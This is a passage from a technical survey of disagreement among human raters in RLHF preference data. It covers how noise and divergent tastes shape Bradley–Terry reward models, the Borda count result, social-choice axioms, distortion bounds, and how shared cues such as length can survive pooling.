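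The appendix gives a lower figure than the headline one. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels of consistent raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all raters on 17 of 150 prompts (11%). Panels of inconsistent raters differed from the panels drawn from all raters on 11 prompts. Together the counts make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine them.

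The measure is also flawed, because a rater can give varied ratings within a theme without changing their mind. Li and colleagues designed their prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful, so a careful rater who distinguishes mild privacy questions from dangerous ones would give varied ratings and could count as inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing such raters improves a reward model, and they describe this as an open question.

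Li and colleagues attribute disagreement in the same dataset to raters' values and experience. Raters who had seen more abuse online or used social media more gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. These effects were small. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included interactions between traits. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%. They point out that most of the variation is between prompts, which limits how much raters' traits could explain.

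Stronger evidence that raters differ in stable ways comes from safety models, which predicted ratings better after adapting to individual raters. Adapting couldn't have helped if people answered at random. But some of the improvement may come from accounting for raters who are stricter about everything, and general strictness has no effect when a person compares two responses.

### Shifts in a rater's state

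Some instability might come from conditions that raters share. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that stress or repeated exposure to distressing material can shift many raters' choices in the same direction. They suggest that raters under prolonged strain may come to favour responses that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation.

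Suppose a share f of the labels comes from raters in such a state, and that the state raises their probability of choosing a validating response by δ. If that probability is normally p₀, the share of all labels that favour the validating response becomes

p₀ + fδ.

With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more labels doesn't remove this shift, because the errors are all in the same direction. Shared working conditions would also make the labels less informative than the same number of independent labels. If raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

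These numbers are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk didn't measure any rater's state or any shift in labels. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label unsafe material. They argue that preference raters often work for the same kinds of contractors under similar conditions, but they acknowledge that public evidence doesn't show strain from one job affecting labels in the other. They say a developer with rater identities and timestamps could test their idea, and possibly find evidence against it, by checking whether people's choices drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts.

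Even if tiredness does affect raters' choices, it would explain very little disagreement. If each rater's chance of picking a particular response rises from 50% to 53%, agreement between two raters rises from 50% to only 50.2%. This effect would be label noise, since the raters would choose differently once rested, but it would barely change agreement statistics, and averaging the labels wouldn't remove it.

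### How the task affects agreement

Developers can also change how much raters disagree by changing what they ask raters to do. In *DMoERM*, Quan (2024) argues that people often disagree because one response is better in some respects and worse in others. Quan randomly divided 200 pairs of responses to creative writing and similar tasks into two groups. Three annotators ranked the first group directly. For the second group, they first scored each response on how well it followed the request and on its expressiveness, readability, richness and logic, then gave an overall preference. The annotators agreed more on the separate qualities than on the direct rankings, and they also agreed more on overall preference when they had scored the qualities first.

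The two groups contained different pairs, so some of the increase could be due to chance. The rest has two possible explanations. Scoring each quality may keep raters from deciding based on whichever feature happens to stand out, which would make their judgements more stable. It also gives every rater the same checklist, which may hide real differences in what they care about. Two raters with different tastes can disagree and both be correct, so Quan is wrong to treat an agreement rate of 60% to 75% as proof that at least 25% of the data is noise.

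Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 graduate students rate individual responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, choose between the same responses in pairs. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. When Dsouza and Kovatchev converted the ratings into choices, two students agreed on 54% of pairs, not far below the 59% for direct choices, and weighted kappa was nearly the same. They found no evidence that pairwise comparisons produce better data than ratings, although that belief is a common reason for using comparisons.

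Although the level of agreement barely changed, the students disagreed about different pairs in the two formats. The overlap between the most disputed pairs in each format was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with roughly 0.11 to 0.15 for two unrelated sets of the same size. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few pairs are ambiguous in every format and that disagreement depends more on the task than on the pair.

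Raters' uncertainty could produce the same result. If the students were unsure about many pairs, chance would partly determine which ones they disagreed about, and a second round in the same format would also have produced a different set of disputed pairs. The students did each task only once, so the study can't separate the two explanations. Dsouza and Kovatchev combined the labels from both formats, but the disputed pairs still had no clear winner, and agreement was near chance.

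### How much of the disagreement is stable

Repeated choices make it possible to estimate how much disagreement comes from stable differences between raters. Suppose each rater has some probability of choosing response A from a given pair, and this probability may differ between raters. Let a be the chance that two raters agree and r the chance that one rater makes the same choice twice. Averaging over raters gives

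r − a = 2 × (the variance of this probability between raters).

Since 1 − a is the total rate of disagreement, the share of it that comes from stable differences is

(r − a) / (1 − a).

The share is 100% for raters in fixed camps and zero for raters who all waver in the same way.

When raters agree 65% of the time, which is typical of preference data, stable differences between them account for most disagreement only if each rater repeats more than 82.5% of their own choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that participants repeated only 68% of their choices, and 74% when their preference was strong. Those participants judged replies to their own queries, so the result doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that differences in taste cause most of the disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. But that conclusion requires raters to be considerably more consistent than these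 participants were.

Dsouza and Kovatchev come closest to measuring raters' agreement with themselves and with each other on the same pairs. Their students' ratings matched their own direct choices 60% of the time, while two different students matched 54% of the time on ratings and 59% on choices. The last two figures average 56.5%, which is 3.5 points below the first and gives a stable share of about 8%. The same calculation with weighted kappa, which gives more weight to outright reversals, gives about 18%. Both shares are closer to minimums than to estimates, because the students would probably have been more consistent with themselves if they had repeated the task in the same format. The 3.5-point gap is also small enough to be sampling error.

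The stable share includes mistakes as well as taste, because a rater who consistently misunderstands the instructions, or lacks the knowledge to spot a mathematical error, will give the same label again. The unstable remainder mixes slips with unsettled judgements, and repeating the question can't separate those either. The 14% and 24% of diverging pairs with errors in a response give some idea of how often missed mistakes could matter, but they exclude other kinds of slips.

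Much of the disagreement among raters probably arises because they have no settled judgement, especially when the two responses are close. Stable differences in taste account for some of the rest, but the available studies don't set a useful upper limit on their share. No one has shown that most disagreement comes from slips, or that most of it comes from taste.

A developer could narrow down the causes of disagreement at little cost. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing raters 5% to 8% of their items again, preferably in a later session, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In a project with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

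## What the Bradley–Terry loss converges to when raters differ

Conflicting labels can come from random noise or from stable differences in taste among raters. Uniform random noise shrinks the margins between the reward model's scores but usually leaves the order of the responses intact. With stable differences in taste, the order can reflect the mix of raters in the dataset rather than a preference they share.

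### Random flips shrink the margins

Suppose every label has the same chance e of flipping, whatever the pair and whichever response the rater really prefers. If a share p of raters would choose A on careful reflection, a label for A comes either from a preference for A that didn't flip or from a preference for B that did. The share of labels for A is therefore

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

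With enough data on one pair, the reward model fits this share instead of p. The table shows the result when one label in five flips.

| Raters who really prefer A | Labels for A | Margin without flips | Margin with flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |
| 100% | 80% | No limit | 1.39 |

As long as fewer than half of the labels flip, the response that most raters prefer keeps the higher score. Flips shrink the score margin most for strong preferences, because the margin can't exceed 1.39 when 20% of labels flip. Without flips, the margin when 99% of raters prefer a response is more than twice the margin when 90% do. With 20% of labels flipped, it is only about 30% larger.

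Flipped labels also make the margins inconsistent with each other. Suppose that, without flips, A leads B by 1.10 and B leads C by 1.10, so A leads C by 2.20. With flips, the labels on the three pairs imply margins of 0.62, 0.62 and 1.05, which no set of three scores can produce. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted margins are 0.56, 0.56 and 1.12, and A still ranks first and C last.

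Smaller margins keep the trained policy closer to the model it started as. Developers usually penalise the policy for moving away from that model. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give the formula for the best policy under this penalty. It multiplies each response's score by a setting for how hard to optimise, takes the exponential, and multiplies the starting model's probability of that response by the result. With the setting at 1, a margin of 2.20 multiplies the odds of A over B by nine, while a margin of 1.05 multiplies them by only 2.8. A developer can offset much of this difference by optimising harder.

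Sun and colleagues prove that a neural-network reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss converges to the raters' shared scores, up to a constant, as the number of comparisons grows. Their proof assumes that such scores exist and vary smoothly with the response's representation.

### When the flip rate depends on the pair

Raters make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality. Sun and colleagues model this with a chance of a correct label that starts at 50% when the true scores are equal and rises with the gap between them. In one of their examples, the scores of responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution. Raters label about 67% of pairs correctly if their sensitivity to the gap multiplied by the standard deviation of the scores is 1, and 78% if it is 2. A developer can reach the higher figure with more discerning raters or with responses whose scores vary more.

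This kind of noise also preserves the order. If A is truly better than B, A has a larger advantage over any third response than B does, or a smaller disadvantage, so a larger share of labels favor A over that response than favor B over it.

Mistakes that mostly run in one direction are more harmful. Suppose 80% of raters would prefer a short correct answer to a long one with a hidden error, but half of that 80% miss the error and choose the long answer. If the other raters choose as they intended, 40% of the labels favour the short answer. The short answer's reward margin is then −0.41 instead of 1.39, and more labels from the same raters only confirm the wrong order. The shift that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect among strained raters would work the same way.

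Noise can change the reward model's ranking even when the majority label on every pair is right. Suppose 55% of raters prefer A to B, 92% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. If 40% of the labels on the A–C pair flip, perhaps because those two answers are hard to compare, A's share against C drops to 58%. A then wins an average of 57% of comparisons across its two pairs, and B wins 67.5% across its two. The reward model therefore scores B higher than A, although most labels on the A–B pair still favour A.

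### The Borda count theorem

The switch from A to B follows from a general property of the Bradley–Terry loss. For a single pair, the pushes from conflicting labels balance when the predicted probability matches the share of labels. A response that appears in several pairs has only one score, so the model may be unable to match every share at once. Its score stops moving when the pushes cancel across all its pairs, which happens when

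average predicted win rate = average actual win rate.

Raising a response's score raises its predicted win rate against every opponent, so a response with a higher actual win rate needs a higher score. In a theorem about hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues state that the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, a response's average chance of beating another response.

The theorem assumes that the developer has unlimited data, so the label shares are exact, and that each response's score can change without changing any other. It also assumes that the developer draws pairs uniformly, so every two responses are compared equally often. If some response always wins, its best score is infinite, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores and show that the theorem still holds. The theorem covers any source of hidden context.

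Halpern and colleagues trace the balance condition to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results, and they credit Anderson and three co-authors with stating the link to Borda count in 2009. In Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century, each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every candidate ranked below it.

Suppose raters compare three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. A uses equations, B uses plain words, and C is one vague sentence. 60% of raters rank them A, B, C, while the other 40% dislike equations and rank them B, C, A. Each rater always picks the explanation they rank higher.

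A is preferred to B by 60% of raters and to C by 60%, so its average win rate is 0.6. B is preferred to A by 40% and to C by all raters, so its average is 0.7. C is preferred to A by 40% and to B by none, so its average is 0.2. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although most raters prefer A to B. With C's score set to zero, the fitted scores are about 1.55 for B and 1.24 for A.

| Comparison | Raters who choose the first response | Predicted by the fitted model |
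|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

Each prediction is about 18 points off, but the errors cancel for each response. A's predicted win rates of 42% and 78% average 60%, which is its actual win rate.

The reward model fails on the A–B pair because the loss penalises poor probabilities as well as wrong orderings. Giving each response a single score doesn't cause the failure, since scores of 2, 1 and 0 would match the majority on all three pairs. Because of this error, the reward model predicts only 67% of individual labels correctly, while a model that followed the majority on every pair would predict 73%. A reward model can therefore fall short of the best possible accuracy even with unlimited data.

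Keeping only the majority choice for each pair, a small change in data processing, would reverse the result. Some developers who collect several labels per pair do this, and Halpern and colleagues point out that the model then ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority, which is known as the Copeland rule. A beats two responses and B beats one, so A would come first.

### When the scores match expected utility

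Is Borda count a good way to combine raters' preferences? One standard for judging it is expected utility, the average value of a response to the people it is for. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the two agree under one condition. Write each rater's value for a response as the response's average value plus a personal deviation. If the deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, the fitted scores put responses in order of expected utility. (They also require that small differences between deviations be possible, which is true of normal and uniform distributions.)

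The reasoning is similar to that for noise on close pairs. When raters' deviations have the same spread for A and B, the response with the higher average wins more often against any third response. This holds even when raters disagree a great deal, provided they disagree equally about every response.

Raters' tastes are unlikely to meet the condition. A rater who dislikes long answers deviates in the same direction on all of them, so the deviations aren't independent. Some responses also divide people far more than others. In MultiPref, for example, raters diverged on only a minority of pairs.

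Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the contrast in a simulation whose responses are numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, every rater values a response at its own number. From 0.8 upwards, half the raters value it at twice its number and the other half at zero, so the average value still equals the number and expected utility rises all the way to 1. The Borda count rises to 0.90 just below 0.8 and drops to 0.45 just above it, because half the raters reject the responses there. The learned scores followed the Borda count closely, so the responses with the highest average value ended up in the middle of the ranking.

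The college chatbot is a simpler failure. Suppose the Pell Grant information costs the high-income 80% of its users one unit of value each in wasted time and gives the other 20% g units each. Showing it changes average value by

0.2g − 0.8,

which is positive whenever g is greater than 4. Help with paying for college is surely worth more than four times the nuisance of an irrelevant paragraph. But the labels are the same whether g is 2 or 200, so the margin is too.

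Siththaranjan and colleagues show with another example that the reward model's ranking can differ from the ranking by expected utility even when the majority prefers the response with higher expected utility in every pair. Response A is worth 10 to 60% of raters and nothing to the rest. B is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the others. C is worth 2 to everybody. The average values are 6, 2.8 and 2, and most raters prefer A to B, A to C, and B to C. But A's average win rate against the other two is 0.60 and B's is 0.65, so the reward model ranks B first, although A is worth more than twice as much on average.

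Both examples depend on how strongly raters prefer a response. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count equals its average percentile in the raters' own orderings. A rater who finds a response life-changing and one who finds it marginally better than the rest both rank it first, so they contribute equally to its Borda count. Averaging values would give the first rater far more weight. That isn't always desirable, and they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

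### What comparisons cannot reveal

A different loss would not solve the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations judging two responses. Everyone values A at 0. In the first population, half of the raters value B at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In the second, half value B at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. B is better on average for the first population and worse for the second, but half of the labels favour it in both. Any method that uses only the labels must give the same answer for both populations, so it is wrong for at least one.

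This proof assumes that raters always choose the response they value more. If their choices are noisy, how often they choose a response carries some information about how strongly they prefer it. A developer who asked one Bradley–Terry rater about the same pair many times could work out the size of that rater's preference. Pooled labels from different people don't allow this. Suppose 20% of raters value A 10 units more than B, while 80% value it 1 unit less. About 42% of their labels favour A, although they value A 1.2 units more than B on average. A population in which everyone values A 0.34 units less than B produces the same 42%, but in that population B is the better response.

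The logistic function flattens out, so once a rater is nearly certain to choose A, a stronger preference hardly changes the labels. Halpern and colleagues note that the average preference would be recoverable only if the probability of choosing a response rose linearly with its advantage.

More information from each rater could help. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population under certain structural assumptions, including scores that are linear in known features. Under another model, asking raters to pick the best of three responses can also identify the mix. The time a rater takes to answer may indicate how strong the preference is. These results are mainly theoretical, and their conditions may not hold for ordinary preference data.

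Developers could instead record the context. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) treat the user's unstated intent as the hidden context and propose scoring each response separately for each possible intent, then averaging the scores by how likely each intent is. For the college chatbot, this would mean one score for low-income users and another for everyone else. Separate scores would at least show that the users are divided. But they recover the value of the grant information only if choices within each group are noisy enough to reflect how strongly users prefer it. If every low-income user chooses the information every time, developers still can't tell from the labels whether its benefit is small or large.

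A developer could also ask for numerical ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a model fitted to raters' values by least squares converges to expected utility. This requires a rating scale that means the same thing to everyone. A rater who gives the grant information 5 out of 5 may have no way to show that it matters more to them than a 5 does to another user.

### The choice of pairs

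Whether the Borda theorem's condition on pairs holds affects the ranking as much as the raters' preferences do. In the example of the three explanations of Schrödinger's cat, the order depends on which pairs the developer asks about, even if every rater's preferences stay fixed.

| Pairs the raters compare | Order of the fitted scores |
|---|---|
| All three, equally often | B, A, C |
| A–B and A–C | A, then B and C tied |
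| A–B and B–C | A, B, C |
| A–C and B–C | B, A, C |

If all raters shared one scale and differed only by Bradley–Terry noise, any of these designs would give the same order, because the margins would be consistent with each other. The choice of pairs matters here because no single set of scores fits the labels.

In practice, developers sample responses from a language model, which produces some kinds of answer more often than others. Halpern and colleagues prove the theorem for any sampling distribution, provided both responses in a pair come from it independently. Each response's Borda count is then its average win rate against sampled responses. In the example, C is nobody's favourite, but the frequency of one-sentence answers like it determines whether A or B comes first. B comes first if they make up more than 20% of the samples, and A comes first if they make up less.

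Paraphrases can have the same effect. With one copy of each answer in the developer's sample, B ranked first. If the sample instead contains three rewordings of A, three of B and one copy of C, and raters are indifferent between rewordings of the same answer, A's versions rank first because C is only a seventh of the sample. Halpern and colleagues expect near-duplicates to be common because language models often express the same answer in many slightly different ways.

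Procaccia and colleagues propose a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, so that adding a paraphrase doesn't change the scores much. The developer has to decide how to measure closeness, however, and two responses that differ by a single wrong digit may count as paraphrases under one measure but not another.

The theorem's other conditions are also far from practice. If each response appears in only one comparison, a score fitted independently for each response would reflect a single label. Any averaging across labels therefore depends on which responses the reward model represents as similar, and the resulting ranking may not match the Borda ranking exactly.

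### The case for Borda count

Putting B first in the Schrödinger example isn't obviously a mistake, because 40% of raters rank A last, while every rater ranks B first or second. A company that can give only one explanation might reasonably choose the one nobody strongly objects to. Halpern and colleagues present this as the main argument for Borda count, which favours broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones.

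The usual reply is that it can also rank an answer that everyone finds tolerable above one that many people love and others dislike. In the example with values of 10, 3 and 2, this loses more than half of the achievable average value.

The defence also depends on the data containing suitable alternatives. With only two responses, Borda count is the same as majority rule and gives a minority no protection, as in the college example. With more responses, B's advantage as a compromise depends on how often raters compare it with a response they all like less.

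Raters can exploit this dependence. If the 60% who like equations falsely claimed to prefer the one-sentence answer to the plain explanation, B's average win rate would fall from 0.7 to 0.4 and A would come first. Borda count is known to have this weakness, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it makes RLHF vulnerable too. Contractors paid by the hour have little reason to misreport their preferences, but an organised group of users who care what a chatbot says might do so.

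### Restricted scores

Even with its faults, Borda count respects unanimity: if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, show that this guarantee can disappear when scores are no longer free. They study reward models that compute a score as a weighted sum of fixed features of the response, and they assume that each rater's ranking comes from such a sum as well. They test two requirements from voting theory:

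- *Pareto optimality*: if every rater prefers A to B, the model ranks A above B.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the model is able to produce that ranking, it does so.

Free scores meet the first requirement but not the second, as the Schrödinger example shows. Ge and colleagues prove that when scores are linear, the Bradley–Terry loss fails both requirements, as does a broad family of other convex losses, including hinge loss, which is common in classification.

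*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises the proof by Ge and colleagues. They construct two almost identical responses, and every rater prefers the same one. Because the responses' features hardly differ, their scores can't differ much, and ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss. Pairs with larger differences therefore determine the fitted weights, which put the nearly identical pair in the wrong order.

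Ge and colleagues design a loss that counts only majority choices and meets the majority requirement, but they prove that every linear rule based only on majority choices must sometimes violate unanimity. They also construct a more complicated rule that satisfies both requirements. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a more practical algorithm, which produces fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry model on synthetic and real preference data.

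The theorem shows that failures exist, but not how often they occur. Large reward models usually learn their representations along with the final score, so they are less restricted than the linear model. However, Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that the unanimity failure extends to richer classes of models. The result still matters for rater disagreement because the restriction that lets a reward model generalise also lets strong patterns elsewhere in the data, such as shared cues, override a clear preference on a particular pair.

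### Optimised scores

A developer ultimately cares about the policy. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much average value people lose when a policy learns from comparisons instead of from their actual values. They define distortion as

distortion = best achievable average value / average value under the trained policy,

taken over the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 means no loss, while 2 means that the policy may deliver only half of what was achievable.

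In the model, each rater assigns every response a value u between 0 and 1 and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The larger β is, the more consistently raters choose the response they value more. At β = 5, a rater who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 chooses the first 99.3% of the time.

Some loss is unavoidable if each rater judges only one pair. Gölz and colleagues show that, for some population, every method has a distortion of at least

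(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

At β = 5 the bound is about 2.5, so even the best method may obtain only 39% of the achievable value. The bound is worse when raters are more decisive, because their choices then reveal less about how strong their preferences are.

For large β, the distortion of standard RLHF is at least about β, twice this minimum, even when the policy can move freely to the response with the highest score. It can't grow faster than the square of β. If the developer restricts how far the policy can move from its starting model, as is usual, these limits no longer apply and distortion can grow exponentially with β. If the two responses in a pair are not independent samples, no limit based on β holds.

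The restriction makes the policy depend on the sizes of the margins, because each gain in score must be weighed against how far the policy has to move. The Borda theorem doesn't guarantee that those margins are proportional to differences in average value. It does identify the top-ranked response, which is all that determines an unrestricted policy.

These worst-case results show that the loss depends partly on the method, but not how much value a typical chatbot loses. Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use scores. It looks for a policy whose responses raters prefer at least half the time against any other policy. Gölz and colleagues prove that its worst-case loss stays close to the unavoidable minimum for large β, with or without the restriction on the policy. In the Schrödinger example, without that restriction, it would always give the explanation with equations, which 60% of raters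 prefer to each alternative and the other 40% rank last.

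## Why shared cues can survive averaging

When raters have opposing tastes, a reward model may end up rewarding whatever they have in common, even if none of them cares about it much. The argument has four premises:

1. A reward model scores a response by adding up features, such as length, technical depth and tone, each multiplied by a weight.
2. Raters choose as if they did the same, but they weight the features differently.
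3. When a developer pools labels without recording who gave them, opposite weights on a feature cancel.
4. Weights with the same sign don't cancel, so a mild preference that most raters share can outlast a strong one that divides them.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. In every pair, one response is longer by one unit and one is technically deeper by one unit. The longer response is also the deeper one in half of the pairs. All raters give length a weight of +0.5. Half of them give depth a weight of +2, and the other half give it −2. Each rater chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model.

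When the longer response is also the deeper one, raters who like depth see a margin of 2.5 in its favour and choose it 92% of the time. The others see a margin of −1.5 and choose it 18% of the time. Across the whole pool, it wins 55% of comparisons. When the longer response is the shallower one, the two groups' rates swap and it still wins 55%. Because the longer response has the same small advantage in both cases, the reward model fits a weight of about 0.21 for length and zero for depth.

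Two raters from the same camp agree on 78% of comparisons on average, and two from opposite camps on 23%. Agreement across the whole pool is about 51%, so raters would appear to be choosing almost at random. A model trained on one camp could predict 87% of that camp's choices, mostly from depth. A model trained on the pooled data predicts 55%, entirely from length, because both camps share a preference about length, even though it affects their choices less than depth does.

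Pooling reduces the weight on length from 0.5 to 0.21, because raters with strong views on depth seldom let length decide. Length still dominates the pooled scores, but only because the raters' opposing preferences on depth cancel out. When a developer trains a policy on these scores, optimising about 2.3 times as hard would make up for the smaller margins and restore the full pressure towards longer answers, but there would still be no pressure towards more or less depth.

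In this example, the pooled scores are right about average value, because everyone likes the longer response a little more and the two camps' preferences about depth cancel out. But the scores omit those depth preferences, which is harmful because each camp would be much happier with answers at its preferred depth. The scores could do further harm if the policy writes answers far longer than any the raters saw. People who prefer 300 words to 150 may not prefer 3,000 to 300, but a score that rises steadily with length would keep rewarding longer answers.

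### Two routes from a cue to the score

A cue can also gain weight when raters don't disagree at all. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) assume that all raters share one true preference, which depends on "causal" features such as accuracy and is unaffected by "spurious" ones. If length were spurious, changing a response's length while keeping its accuracy fixed would leave raters' preferences unchanged. Length in the worked example is not spurious by this definition, because the raters do like it.

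Their main subject is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. The same analysis covers a Bradley–Terry reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features. They derive the fitted weights for the case where margins are small. With one causal feature and one cue, the result reduces to

weight on the cue = 2(v_c μ_s − k μ_c) / (v_c v_s − k²).

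Here μ_c and μ_s are the average amounts by which the chosen response exceeds the rejected one on the causal feature and on the cue. The average squared differences between the responses on the same two measures are v_c and v_s, and k is the average product of the two differences, which is positive if accurate responses also tend to be longer.

The μ_s term represents the direct route, in which the cue itself predicts the winner. In the worked example, the longer response wins slightly more often, so μ_s is 0.11 for length. Depth has an average difference of zero and no correlation with length, so the formula gives a weight of 0.21, as before. This effect is present from the first training step, when all margins are zero and every label counts equally in the update.

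A cue can predict the winner even if raters don't favour it. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) argues that spurious features are more likely to emerge when a developer generates pairs with only a few combinations of models. If one model wrote every chosen response and another wrote every rejected one, any habit that only the first model had would identify the winner.

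The term with k is the correlated route, in which the cue gains weight through its correlation with features that predict the winner. Moya and colleagues prove that either route gives the cue a non-zero weight unless the two terms cancel exactly. Exact cancellation occurs in an important case, although they treat it as a rare coincidence. Suppose the more accurate response is also the longer one in 80% of pairs, and raters choose the more accurate response 73% of the time, whether or not it is longer. The longer response then wins 64% of comparisons, so length predicts the winner. Its fitted weight is still zero, because length adds no predictive information once the model accounts for which response is more accurate.

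The same cancellation occurs whenever labels follow a Bradley–Terry model that depends only on causal features and the reward model can measure all of those features. Moya and colleagues therefore overstate how hard it is to avoid relying on a cue. Real reward models probably cannot measure all the causal features, though, because accuracy is much harder to measure than length.

Suppose the raters and pairs are the same, but the reward model now identifies the more accurate response only 75% of the time, with errors unrelated to length. Length now carries information that the model's own estimate of accuracy lacks. With unlimited data, the fitted weights are 0.35 for estimated accuracy and 0.48 for length, so the model relies more on length even though no rater cares about it.

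Random label noise hardly affects that balance. If noisier raters chose the more accurate response only 60% of the time, the weights would fall to about 0.14 and 0.20, shrinking by nearly the same proportion. With enough data, then, random noise alone doesn't push a reward model towards length. Labelling errors do if they favour longer responses, or if they make the harder feature too difficult to learn from a limited dataset.

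More data from the same source removes neither route, because the quantities in the formula are averages over that source, and a larger sample only gives more precise estimates of them. Relying on a cue does no harm while its relationship with quality stays the same, but it causes errors when that relationship changes. Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network on synthetic pairs in which a cue correlated with quality, then tested it on pairs with the correlation reversed. According to their summary of the work, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, accuracy on the reversed pairs was about 25%, well below chance, and stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

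### Random labels on tied pairs

As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose tie training, which adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in the cue and labels the winner at random. One such pair might contain a clear answer and the same answer padded with repetition. If the reward model scores the padded version higher, the labels against that version change the scores more than the labels for it. As with any evenly split labels, the margin between the two versions shrinks to zero. The pair doesn't change the weight on accuracy, because the versions are equally accurate.

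The effect depends on the share of ties in the training data, t, and on how much the tied responses differ in the cue. Let ρ be their average squared difference in the cue divided by the same average for ordinary pairs. In the simplest case that Moya and colleagues analyse, the cue keeps at most this fraction of its former weight:

(1 − t) / (1 − t + tρ).

If 10% of pairs are ties and these differ no more than ordinary pairs, the cue may keep up to 90% of its weight. If ρ is 5, that limit falls to 64% with 10% ties and 32% with 30% ties. The result assumes small margins and some stability in how the remaining weights respond.

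In the neural network experiment, accuracy on the reversed pairs rose from about 25% to 70% when ties made up a quarter of a large training set. Moya and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to recommend one of two invented hotels. Price, distance and star rating decided which hotel was better, but details such as building age and lobby size were almost perfectly correlated with quality in the training data.

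| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in the irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ greatly in them | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both kinds of tie added the same amount of data, so the extra 10 points in the last column come from the choice of ties. The experiment favours the method because the researchers built the dataset and knew which details were irrelevant. With real responses, someone has to find pairs of equal quality.

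If two responses are equally good in substance, and half of raters prefer the longer one while half prefer the shorter one, their pooled labels look like the random labels in tie training and pull the weight on length towards zero. Disagreement about depth or length removes that feature from the scores. A low agreement rate therefore predicts that a reward model will rely on length only if raters disagree mainly about other things.

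Raters who have no settled preference may not have this effect. A rater required to choose between two equally good responses may let length decide. If 60% of such choices went to the longer response, the labels would support a margin of 0.41 in its favour, so length would directly affect the score. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* gives a similar warning about training on very slight preferences, because spurious features are likely to influence these judgements. Labelling tied pairs at random avoids the problem because it ignores raters' choices.

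Disagreement about a cue also has no effect on a pair unless the reward model already gives the two responses different scores. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) derive how each tie changes reliance on a cue and find that some ties increase it, because training adjusts the other weights at the same time. A model trained on the 500 ties with the largest score differences reached 92.1% accuracy on a reversed version of the hotel task, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties chosen at random.

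### How well the premises hold

Opposite weights cancel completely only if the two camps balance. The table shows the worked example with different shares of raters who like depth and everything else unchanged.

| Raters who like depth | Average of raters' weights on depth | Fitted weight on depth | Fitted weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 55% | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
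| 75% | 1.0 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

The reward model gives depth more weight than length once the larger camp exceeds about 57% of raters. At 60%, the average rater still weights length more, at 0.5 compared with 0.4 for depth, but the reward model favors depth because strong feelings about depth decide most individual choices. In such a population, the reward model gives length, the shared cue, too little weight compared with what raters value on average.

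Nearly all raters want correct answers, and averaging preserves that preference along with their shared preferences for surface features. The example with balanced camps can include correctness as a third feature, on which the two responses differ by one unit. If every rater gives it a weight of 2, the fitted weights are about 1.07 for correctness, 0.35 for length and zero for depth. Agreement rises from 51% to 62%, close to the 63% that Anthropic reported. An agreement rate in the usual range is therefore compatible with a model that gives correctness about three times the weight of length.

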